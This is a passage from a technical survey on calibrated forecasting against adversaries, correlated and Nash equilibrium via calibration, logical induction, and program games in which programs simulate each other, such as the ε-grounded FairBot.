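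Fallenstein and colleagues' players would defect even against a copy, because they hold the other player's behaviour fixed when they compare actions. Dekel and Gul would reject the embedded agent's reasoning because it doesn't hold that behaviour fixed. Meulemans and colleagues defend the embedded agent's reasoning by arguing that agents often do resemble each other, for instance because they come from the same AI model. They also prove that an agent whose beliefs favour short programs will expect some resemblance, because a universe of similar agents takes less code to describe.

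The agents studied by Meulemans and colleagues converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. If two agents always cooperate, their forecasts of cooperation will be accurate. But each may still believe that the other would have defected if it had defected itself, and that belief is never tested because neither defects. Meulemans and colleagues need further conditions to show that the agents approach an equilibrium based on their true similarities.

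## Calibrated forecasts against an adversary

No program can do everything a reflective oracle does. But a program that can make random choices can meet a weaker standard, calibration, against any opponent, even one who knows the program and wants its forecasts to fail.

### Measuring the error

Writers on calibration usually use the example of a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain each day and then sees whether it rains. "Rain" can stand for any yes-or-no event, such as an opponent playing heads.

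For each forecast p that she has used, let n(p) be the number of days on which she used it and m(p) the number of those days on which it rained. Her calibration error is

Σ |m(p) − p·n(p)|,

where the sum runs over all the forecasts she has used. Each term is the gap between the number of rainy days and the number her forecasts implied. The table shows ten days of forecasts.

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days implied | Actual rainy days | Gap |
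|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The total error is 2, or 0.2 per day. A forecaster is calibrated in the long run if her error per day approaches zero. It rained on four of the ten days, so forecasting 40 percent every day would have produced no error, but it would not have distinguished the rainy days from the dry ones.

### Why a deterministic forecaster fails

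A coherent Bayesian forecaster starts with a probability for every possible course of the weather and updates by the rules of probability. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that such a forecaster is certain she will be calibrated, but her certainty comes from her starting probabilities, which may be wrong. Dawid doubted, but did not rule out, that some starting probabilities would make her calibrated whatever the weather did.

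*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proves the claim in its title with an example in which the weather depends on the forecast. If the forecast is 50 percent or less, the true chance of rain is 50 points higher. If the forecast is more than 50 percent, the true chance is 100 percent minus the forecast. A forecast of 30 percent produces rain on 80 percent of days, and a forecast of 70 percent produces rain on 30 percent. Scriven's contrarian reverses forecasts in a similar way but leaves a forecast of 50 percent correct. In Oakes's example, the true chance jumps at 50 percent, so no forecast is correct.

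Dawid replied in the same journal with a simpler construction, described in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008). It rains if the forecast probability of rain is below 50 percent and stays dry otherwise. If rain counts as 1 and dry as 0, every forecast is off by at least 0.5. Forecasts with the same value are all wrong in the same direction, so their errors never cancel, and the average calibration error is at least 0.5.

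An adversary who controls the weather and knows the forecaster's deterministic rule can work out all her forecasts in advance. He can therefore write down the whole sequence of wet and dry days before the first one, without waiting to hear each day's forecast, by repeating the contrarian construction for every day.

Mark Schervish showed that every deterministic forecaster fails on uncountably many sequences, and Dawid answered that a Bayesian forecaster gives the sequences on which she fails a total probability of zero. In *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, Belot (2013) replied that these sequences are nevertheless typical in the topological sense. In his proof, two players take turns extending the weather record by as many days as they like. Whatever the first player does, the second can add enough of Dawid's perverse weather on each turn to push the forecaster's average error away from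 zero again. Typical sequences need not be probable. If a fair coin decides the weather, a forecaster who always announces 50 percent is calibrated with probability 1, yet she fails on typical sequences.

### Randomizing the forecast

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) showed that a forecaster can stay calibrated against an adversary by randomizing. Hart (2022) writes in *Calibrated Forecasts* that they had a technical report ready in 1991, but that many journal editors rejected it, saying the result "cannot be true".

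Hart calls the adversary who controls the weather the "rainmaker". The result depends on what the rainmaker is allowed to know and when. Each day has three steps.

1. The forecaster looks at the history and chooses a probability for each forecast she might make.
2. The rainmaker decides whether it will rain. He may know her method, all past forecasts and all past weather, so he can calculate the probabilities she chose in step 1.
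3. The forecaster draws her forecast at random, and both see the forecast and the weather.

The rainmaker must decide whether to make it rain before he sees the forecaster's random draw. If he could see the draw first, he would apply Dawid's rule to the forecast she announced, and randomizing would not help her.

Hart found a short proof in 1995. Suppose the game lasts T days and the forecaster chooses from N evenly spaced forecasts, so that every probability is within 1/(2N) of one of them. With N = 10, she can announce 5 percent, 15 percent, and so on up to 95 percent.

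1. Treat forecasting as a finite game in which the forecaster wants a low average calibration error and the rainmaker wants a high one.
2. Suppose she knew his strategy, including any randomizing. After any history, she could calculate the chance of rain and announce the nearest permitted forecast. Rounding would add at most 1/(2N) to her average error.
3. Rain may still come more or less often than its probability, by luck. The expected average error from this source is at most ½√(N/T). If T is at least N³, this is also at most 1/(2N), so her expected average error is at most 1/N.
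4. Von Neumann's minimax theorem concerns finite games of this kind with mixed strategies. If the forecaster has, for each strategy of the rainmaker, a reply that keeps the expected error to 1/N, then she has a single mixed strategy that does so against all of them.

The last step is surprising because it removes the assumption that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy. It would be invalid without randomization. In Matching Pennies, for example, each side of the coin has a winning reply, but no single side wins against both. The forecaster is guaranteed an average error of at most 0.1 after 1,000 days with ten possible forecasts, or 0.01 after a million days with a hundred.

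The proof shows that the strategy exists but does not describe it. Several explicit procedures are known, and Hart considers the one in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) the simplest. To see how hedging between neighbouring forecasts can work, suppose a forecaster has sometimes forecast a 40 percent chance of rain and sometimes 50 percent. It has rained on three more of the 40 percent days than her forecasts implied, and on three fewer of the 50 percent days. The two gaps add up to six days. She now tosses a fair coin to choose between the two forecasts.

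| | She forecasts 40% | She forecasts 50% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | gaps total 6.6 | gaps total 5.5 | 6.05 |
| Dry | gaps total 5.6 | gaps total 6.5 | 6.05 |

A rainmaker who knew her forecast could add at least 0.5 to the total. Since he has to guess, he adds only 0.05 on average whatever he does, and spacing the forecasts more closely would reduce this. Unless some forecast has no gap, she can find two neighbouring forecasts like these. It can't have rained too rarely after forecasts of 0 or too often after forecasts of 100 percent, so the gaps must change direction somewhere in between. If the two gaps differ in size, she can weight the coin towards the forecast with the smaller gap.

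An adversary can prevent a forecaster with a fixed set of possible forecasts from ever eliminating her error. V'yugin studied a rainmaker who keeps it dry if the forecaster is more likely than not to announce a forecast above 50 percent, and makes it rain otherwise. If her possible forecasts are always at least Δ apart, he can keep bringing the average error among her high forecasts or among her low ones back to at least about Δ/4, which is 0.025 for forecasts ten percentage points apart. To make her error vanish, she has to space her possible forecasts more and more closely over time.

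A computer with a source of random numbers is enough for all of this. For any given T and N, a program could in principle solve Hart's finite game. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) describes a stronger result from 2003. Some computable randomized forecasters are calibrated in the long run on every selection of days that a program can make, such as every second day or every day after rain.

### How quickly the error shrinks

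Hart's proof also explains the classical bound on total error. Over T days, rounding contributes up to T/(2N), and luck contributes up to ½√(NT). Increasing N, the number of possible forecasts, reduces the first amount and raises the second. The best choice is N = T^(1/3), which gives a total error of about T^(2/3).

Foster and Vohra's upper bound of order T^(2/3) stood for more than two decades. The simplest lower bound was √T, because the number of heads in T tosses of a fair coin typically differs from T/2 by about that much. In 2021, Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised the lower bound to T^0.528. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues improved both bounds in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024). They proved that a forecaster can keep total error to T^(2/3 − ε) for some constant ε > 0, and that an adversary can choose weather that forces an error of order T^0.54389,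 even without reacting to the forecasts.

These bounds come from a game on a row of cells. One player points at an empty cell. The other may erase any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to its right, and then puts a plus or minus in the cell. The first player wants many signs to survive, and the second wants few.

Each cell represents a range of forecasts. A plus means it has rained too often when the forecaster used that range, and a minus means too seldom. The cell the first player points at represents today's chance of rain. If that chance is low, the forecaster can correct a plus further to the right by announcing the higher forecast, because a probably dry day reduces the excess of rain there. Dagan and colleagues proved that a forecaster can beat T^(2/3) if the second player can limit the surviving signs to n^(1 − ε) in a game of n cells and n rounds, and then found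 a strategy that does so.

They did not calculate how far their method lowers the exponent below two thirds, and the method relied on the minimax theorem, which doesn't supply an efficient forecasting procedure. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) provides one. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) derives the first explicit exponent below two thirds, 0.662942288. The table shows each bound for a million days, without constant factors.

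| Bound on total error | Source | Value for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At most T^(2/3) | Foster and Vohra | 10,000 |
| At most T^0.66294 | Dai and Fishelson | 9,500 |
| At least T^0.54389 | Dagan and colleagues | 1,830 |
| At least T^0.528 | Qiao and Valiant | 1,470 |
| At least T^0.5 | Fair coin tosses | 1,000 |

The improvement on the classical bound is about 5 percent at this length, and the omitted constants could easily outweigh it. The best possible exponent remains unknown.

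### Correlated equilibrium and swap regret

In the repeated Battle of the Sexes, two players might let a public coin decide whether both play *a* or both play *b*. Each then averages 1.5, compared with only 2/3 in the equilibrium where they mix independently. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because when it calls for *a*, each player knows the other will play *a*.

This is a correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over actions in which no player, told only his own action, expects to gain by switching to another. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent. In Matching Pennies, the only correlated equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails independently with equal probability. In the donation game, the only one is mutual defection.

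Suppose each player makes calibrated forecasts of what the others will do and always plays a best response to the current forecast, breaking ties by a fixed rule. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) shows that the long-run frequencies of their joint actions then approach the set of correlated equilibria.

1. Take all the rounds in which the first player chose some action *a*, and group them by her forecast.
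2. Within each group, *a* was a best response to the forecast, and calibration makes the other player's actual frequencies match the forecast. No other action would therefore have earned her more over that group of rounds.
3. Adding up the groups, no single replacement for *a* would have earned her more over all the rounds in which she chose it.
4. The same holds for every action of every player. Now suppose a referee draws one past round at random and tells each player only their own action from that round. Nobody gains by choosing something else, so the frequencies of play form a correlated equilibrium.

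Suppose the first player in Matching Pennies gives her opponent a 60 percent chance of playing heads in each of 400 rounds and a 90 percent chance in each of another 100. She plays heads in all 500. If her forecasts are exactly calibrated, her opponent plays heads in 240 + 90 = 330 rounds and tails in 170. She wins a net 160 and would have lost 160 by always playing tails.

Small calibration errors weaken the conclusion only slightly. In Matching Pennies, each percentage point of error in the forecast probability changes the difference in payoff between heads and tails by 0.04. With an average calibration error of 0.01, replacing one side with the other could have raised the player's average payoff by at most 0.04. The frequencies of play may also keep moving within the set of correlated equilibria without settling on one.

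Step 3 means that the player has no swap regret. Her swap regret is the total extra payoff she would have earned if, for each action she used, she had played the single best replacement in every round where she used it, with the other players' moves unchanged. If every player's swap regret per round approaches zero, the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria.

Ordinary regret is a weaker measure that compares her total only with what she would have earned by playing a single action throughout. The table shows 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors in which ordinary regret does not detect a habit that lowers her total.

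| Rounds | She plays | He plays | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Rock | Paper | −100 |
| 100 | Paper | Rock | 100 |
| 100 | Scissors | Paper | 100 |

Her total is 100. Always playing paper or always playing scissors would also have earned 100, and always playing rock would have earned −200, so she has no ordinary regret. But if she had played scissors whenever she played rock, she would have earned 300, so her swap regret is 200.

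A player can also reduce her swap regret without making forecasts. In a procedure that Hart and Mas-Colell described in 2000, she calculates, for each alternative to her last action, how much more she would have earned so far by using the alternative every time she used that action. She then switches to each alternative with a probability proportional to this amount. Such direct methods can reduce regret faster than methods that rely on ordinary calibration. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) obtains total errors of order √T for a family of regret measures that includes swap regret, and notes that arguments from ordinary calibration error can't reach this rate.

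The theorem assumes that every player responds to forecasts in this way, and a player may do better by exploiting others who do. Schipper proved that his objection to learning rules that lead to Nash equilibrium also applies to uncoupled rules that lead to correlated equilibrium. In Schipper's game, if Colin best-responds to calibrated forecasts, Rowena could exploit him by always playing bottom.

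### Forecasts the adversary may see

The ordinary measure of calibration error can change greatly when forecasts barely change. Suppose it rains on five days out of ten. A forecaster who announces 50 percent every day has no calibration error. If she announces 50.1 percent on the first day, 50.2 percent on the second, and so on, each day counts as a separate group and her error is about 5.

Smooth calibration error avoids this by combining nearby forecasts. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, define it as the largest value of

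Σ f(pₜ)(yₜ − pₜ),

where pₜ is the forecast on day t, and yₜ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The function f gives each forecast a weight between −1 and 1. It can be any function whose weights for two forecasts differ by no more than the forecasts themselves do. A sceptic can therefore give special attention to forecasts near 50 percent, but can't treat 49.9 percent very differently from 50.1 percent.

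This restriction defeats Dawid's rainmaker. Suppose the forecaster alternates between 49.9 percent and 50.1 percent for 1,000 days, and it rains every time she gives the lower forecast and never when she gives the higher one. Her ordinary calibration error is 501. In the smooth measure, the weights for the two forecasts can differ by at most 0.002, so the errors cancel almost completely, leaving a total of about 0.5.

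Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2018), in *Defensive Forecasting*, show how a deterministic forecaster can pass gradual tests of this kind. A sceptic bets against her. Before each forecast, he announces how much he would stake on rain at every possible forecast p, where a negative stake is a bet on dry weather. If his stake varies continuously with p, she can always choose a forecast at which he cannot make money.

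- If his stake is zero at some p, she announces that p, and he bets nothing.
- If he would bet on rain at every p, she announces 100 percent, so that he can't profit from rain.
- If he would bet on dry weather at every p, she announces 0.

One of these cases must apply, because a continuous function can't change from positive to negative without passing through zero. The sceptic never makes a profit, whatever the weather does. The same fact about continuous functions explains why public forecasts have fixed points, but here the forecaster doesn't need to know how the weather will react to her forecast.

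Vovk and colleagues turned this into a simple algorithm. For each p, it adds up the errors of past forecasts, giving more weight to forecasts close to p. It then announces a p at which the total is zero. They tried it on 1,000 random bits, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones. Its forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. They rose when the ones began, but slowed near one half, the frequency of ones in the random bits.

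The method is deterministic, so the forecaster has no random draw to hide. Foster and Hart (2018) emphasize in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* that she can publish each forecast before the rainmaker decides and still be smoothly calibrated, a guarantee that is impossible for ordinary calibration.

Smooth calibration is also easier to achieve quickly. Ji and Gu report a deterministic method from 2025 whose forecasts are close to perfectly calibrated on every sequence. Over T days, changing them by a total of at most 2√T + 1 would make them perfectly calibrated, which is at most 2,001 for a million days. Ji and Gu also proved that no method can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √T, because a rainmaker can force an expected smooth calibration error of at least 9√T/155, or about 58 over a million days.

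Tossing a fair coin would not give the rainmaker this result, because a forecaster can adjust her forecasts slightly to offset earlier errors. Ji and Gu's rainmaker counters this by making further rain more likely when it has rained more than she forecast. She can then reduce the total error only by making forecasts that can count against her in a gradual test. If the accumulated error reaches √T/3, he repeats the same weather until the end, and she can no longer reduce the error.

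### From smooth calibration to Nash equilibrium

Players who use smooth calibration can get closer to Nash equilibrium than players who use ordinary calibration. Kakade and Foster made this connection in 2004, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, and Foster and Hart developed it further.

1. All players use the same deterministic method to forecast everyone's actions. They see the same history, so they all arrive at the same forecast.
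2. Each player randomizes independently, using a smoothed best response to the forecast. Similar forecasts therefore produce similar behaviour.
3. Consider the rounds with forecasts close to some frequently used value. Smooth calibration makes the actual frequencies of play close to the forecast, and the players' smoothed responses determine those frequencies.
4. The forecast must therefore be close to the behaviour it produces. Each player is then almost best-responding to what the others really do, which makes their behaviour an approximate Nash equilibrium.

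In Matching Pennies, a forecast that both players will play heads 70 percent of the time would make the first player favour heads and the second favour tails. The second would then play heads less than half the time, so the players can't keep making this forecast and remain calibrated. They can remain calibrated only if they keep their forecasts near one half for both players.

Foster and Hart show that play is close to a Nash equilibrium in almost all rounds, even though each player remembers only a limited history and doesn't know the others' payoffs. This is compatible with Hart and Mas-Colell's proof that players with such limited memories can't be guaranteed to converge to equilibrium, because the players may never stop departing from it occasionally. It is also compatible with Foster and Young's theorem about private payoffs, because smoothed responses are only nearly optimal.

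### What calibrated forecasts leave out

Dagan and colleagues give an example in which it rains every day in the first half of a period and stays dry throughout the second. One forecaster announces a 100 percent chance of rain each day in the first half and 0 percent in the second, while another announces 50 percent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated and get the same calibration score, but only the first forecaster's predictions help people decide when to carry an umbrella. Vovk and colleagues point out that a forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated while ignoring useful information, such as clouds.

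Checking calibration on selected rounds rules out some useless forecasts. If an opponent in Matching Pennies alternates between heads and tails, a constant forecast of one half fails when calibration is checked on the odd-numbered rounds alone. But an opponent who knows the forecaster's method can avoid any simple pattern and keep her forecasts near one half. She then passes the test even though she cannot predict his next move. Under Nachbar's standard of learning to predict, these forecasts are wrong whenever the opponent's strategy is deterministic.

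A calibrated player in Matching Pennies has some protection against losing. Over any course of play, either "always heads" or "always tails" would have earned her 0 or more, so if her swap regret per round is close to zero, her average payoff can't be far below 0.

In games where the opponent reacts to her behaviour, she may have no regret and still do badly. Suppose she plays the repeated donation game against an opponent who uses tit for tat, copying her last move. Defecting is a best response to every forecast of his next move, so she always defects. She gets 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, although she could have earned 2 in every round by cooperating. Her swap regret is zero because it compares her actions with his moves held fixed, even though he would have kept cooperating if she had cooperated.

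Calibration also needs many rounds, with the result revealed after each one. A player who makes a single forecast of 70 percent has a calibration error of 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't. Forecasting several players' joint actions takes even more rounds, because there are more possible forecasts to check. Two players with three actions each have nine possible combinations, so if all probabilities are multiples of 10 percent, there are 43,758 different forecasts of their joint play.

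### Sentences about their own price

Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, applied similar methods to mathematical statements. A logical inductor is a program that gives each sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1 every day, and revises these prices as it works through more proofs. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so its price acts as a probability.

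The prices must prevent any trader from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A trader is a program that buys and sells shares using any efficiently computable strategy. Like the sceptic in defensive forecasting, each trader must vary its trades continuously with the prices. Every day, the inductor searches for prices at which the traders it is checking can gain almost nothing, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

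A sentence can refer to its own price, much as a program can obtain its own text. For each day n, let Sₙ be the sentence "the price of Sₙ on day n is below one half". If the price is 0.4, the sentence is true, and a trader who buys a share for 0.4 eventually collects 1. At a price of 0.6 the sentence is false, so a trader can profit by selling. If the price differed from one half by more than some fixed amount on infinitely many days, a trader could repeat these trades without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of Sₙ on day n therefore approaches one half as n grows. If 0.8 replaces one half in the sentence, the price approaches 0.8.

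Sₙ is false if its price is exactly one half and true if the price is just below that. A trader who sold at one half and bought at any lower price would always be right, but trades must vary continuously with price, which rules out such a sudden switch. Anyone can later determine whether Sₙ is true by running the inductor and reading the exact price.

A logical inductor is a deterministic program, so unlike a reflective oracle, it can't answer at random, and its prices only approach one half. The theorem doesn't give a useful bound on how many days this takes.

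## Ending mutual simulation between programs

Calibrated forecasts need a long record of play, which players who meet only once don't have. If these players submit programs that can read each other's code, each program can run the other to see what it does. If both do this, neither finishes, so at least one has to act at some point without running the other. The rule for when to stop simulating affects who wins, whether cooperation is stable, and how many players can take part.

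### Programs that check for a copy

In a program game, each player submits a program, and the actions the programs return determine the payoffs. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program.

The economist Preston McAfee studied games of this kind in 1984, and several authors later reinvented them. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits J. V. Howard with introducing the idea in 1988 and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz with formalizing it in 2004. McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all found the program that Rubinstein also describes, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies of this program form a program equilibrium in the donation game.

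This program compares two texts instead of predicting what the other program will do, so it always halts. A contrarian can't trick it, because a contrarian's text is different and the program therefore defects.

Tennenholtz used the same idea to prove a much more general result, a folk theorem for program games. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates it: a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if independent strategies can produce it and no player gets less than her minmax payoff. This includes unfair agreements. Suppose Alice's program always cooperates with Bob's, Bob's cooperates with hers half the time, and each defects if the other program's text is different in any way. Alice gets 0.5 and Bob gets 2.5, but Alice has no reason to switch programs because she would then get at most 0.

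The disadvantage is that the players must agree on the exact text. In *49* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of one player writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writing "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but both programs defect because their texts differ, as they would if the only difference were an extra space.

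A looser check is easier to abuse. Filan took part in a tournament where many programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a string suggesting the opponent would cooperate. Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament whose winner, he thought, contained the words other programs searched for and defected anyway. A program that responds to its opponent's behaviour would avoid both problems, but it needs a way to find out what that behaviour is.

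### Simulating to a fixed depth

*Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament* gave entrants a sample program that simulates the opponent playing against a program that always cooperates. The sample program cooperates if the opponent cooperates in that simulation, which has depth 1. For greater depths, let A₀ be a program that always plays some default action. A₁ runs the opponent against A₀ and reacts to the result, A₂ runs the opponent against A₁, and so on. Each simulation lowers one program's depth by 1, so when two such programs play each other, the simulations eventually reach A₀ and both programs finish.

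Suppose Alice submits Aₖ, and Bob submits Bₖ, which works the same way. In the donation game, both programs copy the simulated action. In Matching Pennies, Alice wins if the choices match, so her program copies the simulated action, while Bob's plays the opposite. The table shows the results, with Alice's action first.

| Depth k | Donation game, both default to cooperating | Donation game, both default to defecting | Matching Pennies, both default to heads | Matching Pennies, Alice defaults to heads and Bob to tails |
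|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperate, cooperate | Defect, defect | Heads, heads | Heads, tails |
| 1 | Cooperate, cooperate | Defect, defect | Tails, tails | Tails, heads |
| 2 | Cooperate, cooperate | Defect, defect | Heads, heads | Heads, tails |
| 3 | Cooperate, cooperate | Defect, defect | Tails, tails | Tails, heads |

For example, in Matching Pennies at depth 1 with heads as both defaults, Alice's A₁ runs B₁ against A₀. A₀ plays heads, so the simulated B₁ plays tails, and Alice plays tails to match. Bob's B₁ runs A₁ against B₀. B₀ plays heads, so the simulated A₁ also plays heads, and Bob plays tails. Alice has predicted Bob correctly, but Bob is wrong about Alice because he simulated her playing against B₀ instead of B₁.

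Whenever Alice and Bob simulate to the same depth, Alice wins if their defaults match and Bob wins if they differ. Rubinstein's programs also depended on an arbitrary convention, in their case about computations that never end. Defaults can cause problems in the donation game too. If Alice defaults to cooperating and Bob to defecting, she cooperates and he defects whenever their depths are equal.

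If the depths differ, the deeper program always wins at Matching Pennies, whatever the defaults. Suppose Alice uses depth 3 and Bob depth 2. Bob's simulation reaches his own default before it reaches hers, so he makes the same move against A₂ as against A₃. Alice simulates him against A₂ and matches the resulting move. Bob would win in the same way if his depth were greater.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies one-sided simulation, in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other. If there are no ties among the payoffs, the simulating player never simulates with probability 1 in equilibrium. An opponent who knew that she always simulated him would settle on one predictable action, and she could then get a higher payoff by not simulating.

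A fixed depth doesn't make cooperation stable in the donation game, even with cooperative defaults. Suppose Alice submits A₃. Bob can submit a program that cooperates with A₂ and defects against A₃. A₃ runs Bob's program against A₂, and because it cooperates there, A₃ cooperates too. Bob gets 3 and Alice loses 1. Bob can distinguish the real game from the simulation by the number in Alice's program. Cooperation fails in the same way in a repeated game when both players know which round is last.

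In practice, programs usually have a limit on steps rather than depth, and simulation uses extra steps. If each simulated step takes ten real ones, a program with 1,000 steps can simulate at most 100 steps of its opponent. A simulation inside that one can cover at most ten steps, and the next at most one. Two programs with equal budgets therefore can't each follow everything the other does, which is the conflict Lewis and Richardson found in Scriven's argument. Bob can also waste time until just before his deadline, so that Alice runs out of steps before learning his move.

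*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) avoids this overhead in games where payoffs shrink as computation takes longer. Simulating a machine with a universal machine and a clock would lose too much of the payoff, so the proof builds the simulated machine directly into the player's own. This requires the player to know which machine to build in.

### A small chance of not simulating

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld proposed replacing the fixed depth with a random one. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma is called the ε-grounded FairBot.

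1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this program and do whatever it does.

Suppose two copies meet. The first probably runs the second, which probably runs the first, and so on, but each run has a chance ε of stopping there. The probability that the chain gets past n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero, so the programs halt with probability 1. The average number of levels, counting the real program as the first, is

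1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε.

For ε = 0.05, a chain has 20 levels on average, counting the real program and the 19 simulations below it. About 1 percent of chains go past 90 levels. The program at the bottom cooperates, and each program above it copies that choice, up to the real program. The two copies therefore always cooperate.

The small chance ε of cooperating outright also rules out mutual defection between copies. If each copy cooperates with probability p, then p = ε + (1 − ε)p, which holds only for p = 1. Without ε, the equation would be p = p, which any probability satisfies. A program with a reflective oracle can therefore use the same small chance of cooperating, but query the oracle for the opponent's probability of cooperating instead of running the opponent.

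Now suppose the opponent is some other program, which cooperates with the FairBot with probability p. The FairBot gives the opponent its own unchanged text at every level, so the opponent can't tell a simulation from the real game. It behaves the same way in both, and the FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. The opponent therefore expects

3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

If ε is below 2/3, this increases with p, and always cooperating is best. For ε = 0.05, the payoffs are as follows.

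| Opponent's probability of cooperating | FairBot's probability of cooperating | Opponent's payoff | FairBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 1.075 | 0.975 |
| 0.9 | 0.905 | 1.815 | 1.795 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Two FairBots are therefore in equilibrium. The opponent's text matters only through its behaviour, so a FairBot also cooperates with a FairBot that is written differently or uses a different ε.

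Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat. Cooperating without simulating the opponent corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, and copying a simulation corresponds to copying the last move. The numbers also match if the discount factor is δ = 1 − ε. "Always defect" then earns 3 once against tit for tat, which is worth 3ε when multiplied by 1 − δ. The condition ε < 2/3 is equivalent to δ > 1/3, the threshold for cooperation in the repeated donation game.

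Oesterheld extended the method to other two-player games and to any strategy that reacts only to the opponent's last move. Filan points out that this excludes "win-stay, lose-switch", in which a player repeats her last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if he defected. That strategy also depends on the player's own last move, and simulating one action of the opponent doesn't provide it.

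Random stopping also removes most of the advantage of deeper simulation in Matching Pennies. Suppose both programs play heads with probability 0.05. Otherwise, Alice's runs Bob's and copies it, while Bob's runs Alice's and does the opposite. If a and b are their probabilities of playing heads, then

a = 0.05 + 0.95b and b = 0.05 + 0.95(1 − a).

The solution is a ≈ 0.526 and b ≈ 0.501, so the pennies match about half the time. If either player switched to any other program that halts, the new program would win at most about 50.03 percent of games, even with unlimited computing power. It could calculate the other program's probabilities exactly, but to do better it would have to predict that program's random draws. Both original programs come close to the game's only equilibrium without calculating it.

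With a smaller ε, a program loses less to defectors but the simulation takes longer. Reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the average from 20 levels to 1,000. Filan finds it wasteful for two programs to simulate each other for so long without gaining any information. Oesterheld agrees, and suggests that a program might analyse its opponent's code first to speed up the simulation. Drawing random numbers also takes time, which can leave a game without a Nash equilibrium, just as Halpern and Pass's penalty for randomizing can. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (2015) shows this for players with a fixed number of steps.

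The derivation also assumes that the opponent halts. If the opponent runs forever, the FairBot does too, except when it cooperates without simulating the opponent. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined in such cases and compare only programs that halt against each other.

### Several players

With three players, a program might want to simulate both of the others, each of which would then start two simulations of its own. If a program makes m calls whenever it simulates, it makes m(1 − ε) calls on average. The simulations form a branching process, like a family tree in which everyone has m children with probability 1 − ε and none otherwise. Such a tree dies out with certainty only if the average number of children is at most 1, so the programs halt with probability 1 only if

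m(1 − ε) ≤ 1.

For m = 2, this requires ε to be at least one half. With ε = 0.05, each program makes 1.9 calls on average. A program halts if it stops at once or if both its simulations halt, so its halting probability h satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h². The correct value is the smaller solution, h = 0.05/0.95, or about 5 percent. When m(1 − ε) = 1, the programs always halt, but the average number of simulations is infinite.

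Simulating only one other player keeps m at 1, and in some games this is enough to sustain cooperation. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player either gives 1 to everyone, including herself, or keeps 2 for herself. If each program simulates one of the others at random and copies its choice, cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to one third.

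This doesn't work if the players need to know who defected first. In another example, Bob and Carol can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Alice can leave the payoffs alone, or punish Bob or Carol by taking 3 from one and giving it to the other. If Alice runs only Bob's program and sees it defect, she can't tell whom to punish, because Bob may have defected first or may be punishing Carol for defecting in a deeper simulation.

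### Drawing the depth first

Cooper and colleagues end mutual simulation by having each program choose its depth before it simulates anything. In the first version, all programs read the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1.

1. Count how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and call this T.
2. If T is 0, make the opening move of some strategy for the repeated game.
3. Otherwise, run every player's program, including your own, on shortened sequences that leave out the first number, the first two, and so on up to the first T.
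4. Treat the results as a record of T rounds, and make the move that the strategy prescribes after that record.

Leaving out a number lowers T, so every simulation is at an earlier "time step" than the program that runs it. The chain of simulations must therefore end, however many players there are. A program can't compute how many numbers are missing from its sequence, so it can't determine whether it is in a simulation.

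Many of the simulations are duplicates. With three players and T = 19, a program that reran each one whenever it came up would start about 275 billion runs, only 57 of them different. Such a program's average running time is infinite if ε is below one half. Storing each result the first time it is computed makes the average finite, and it then grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε.

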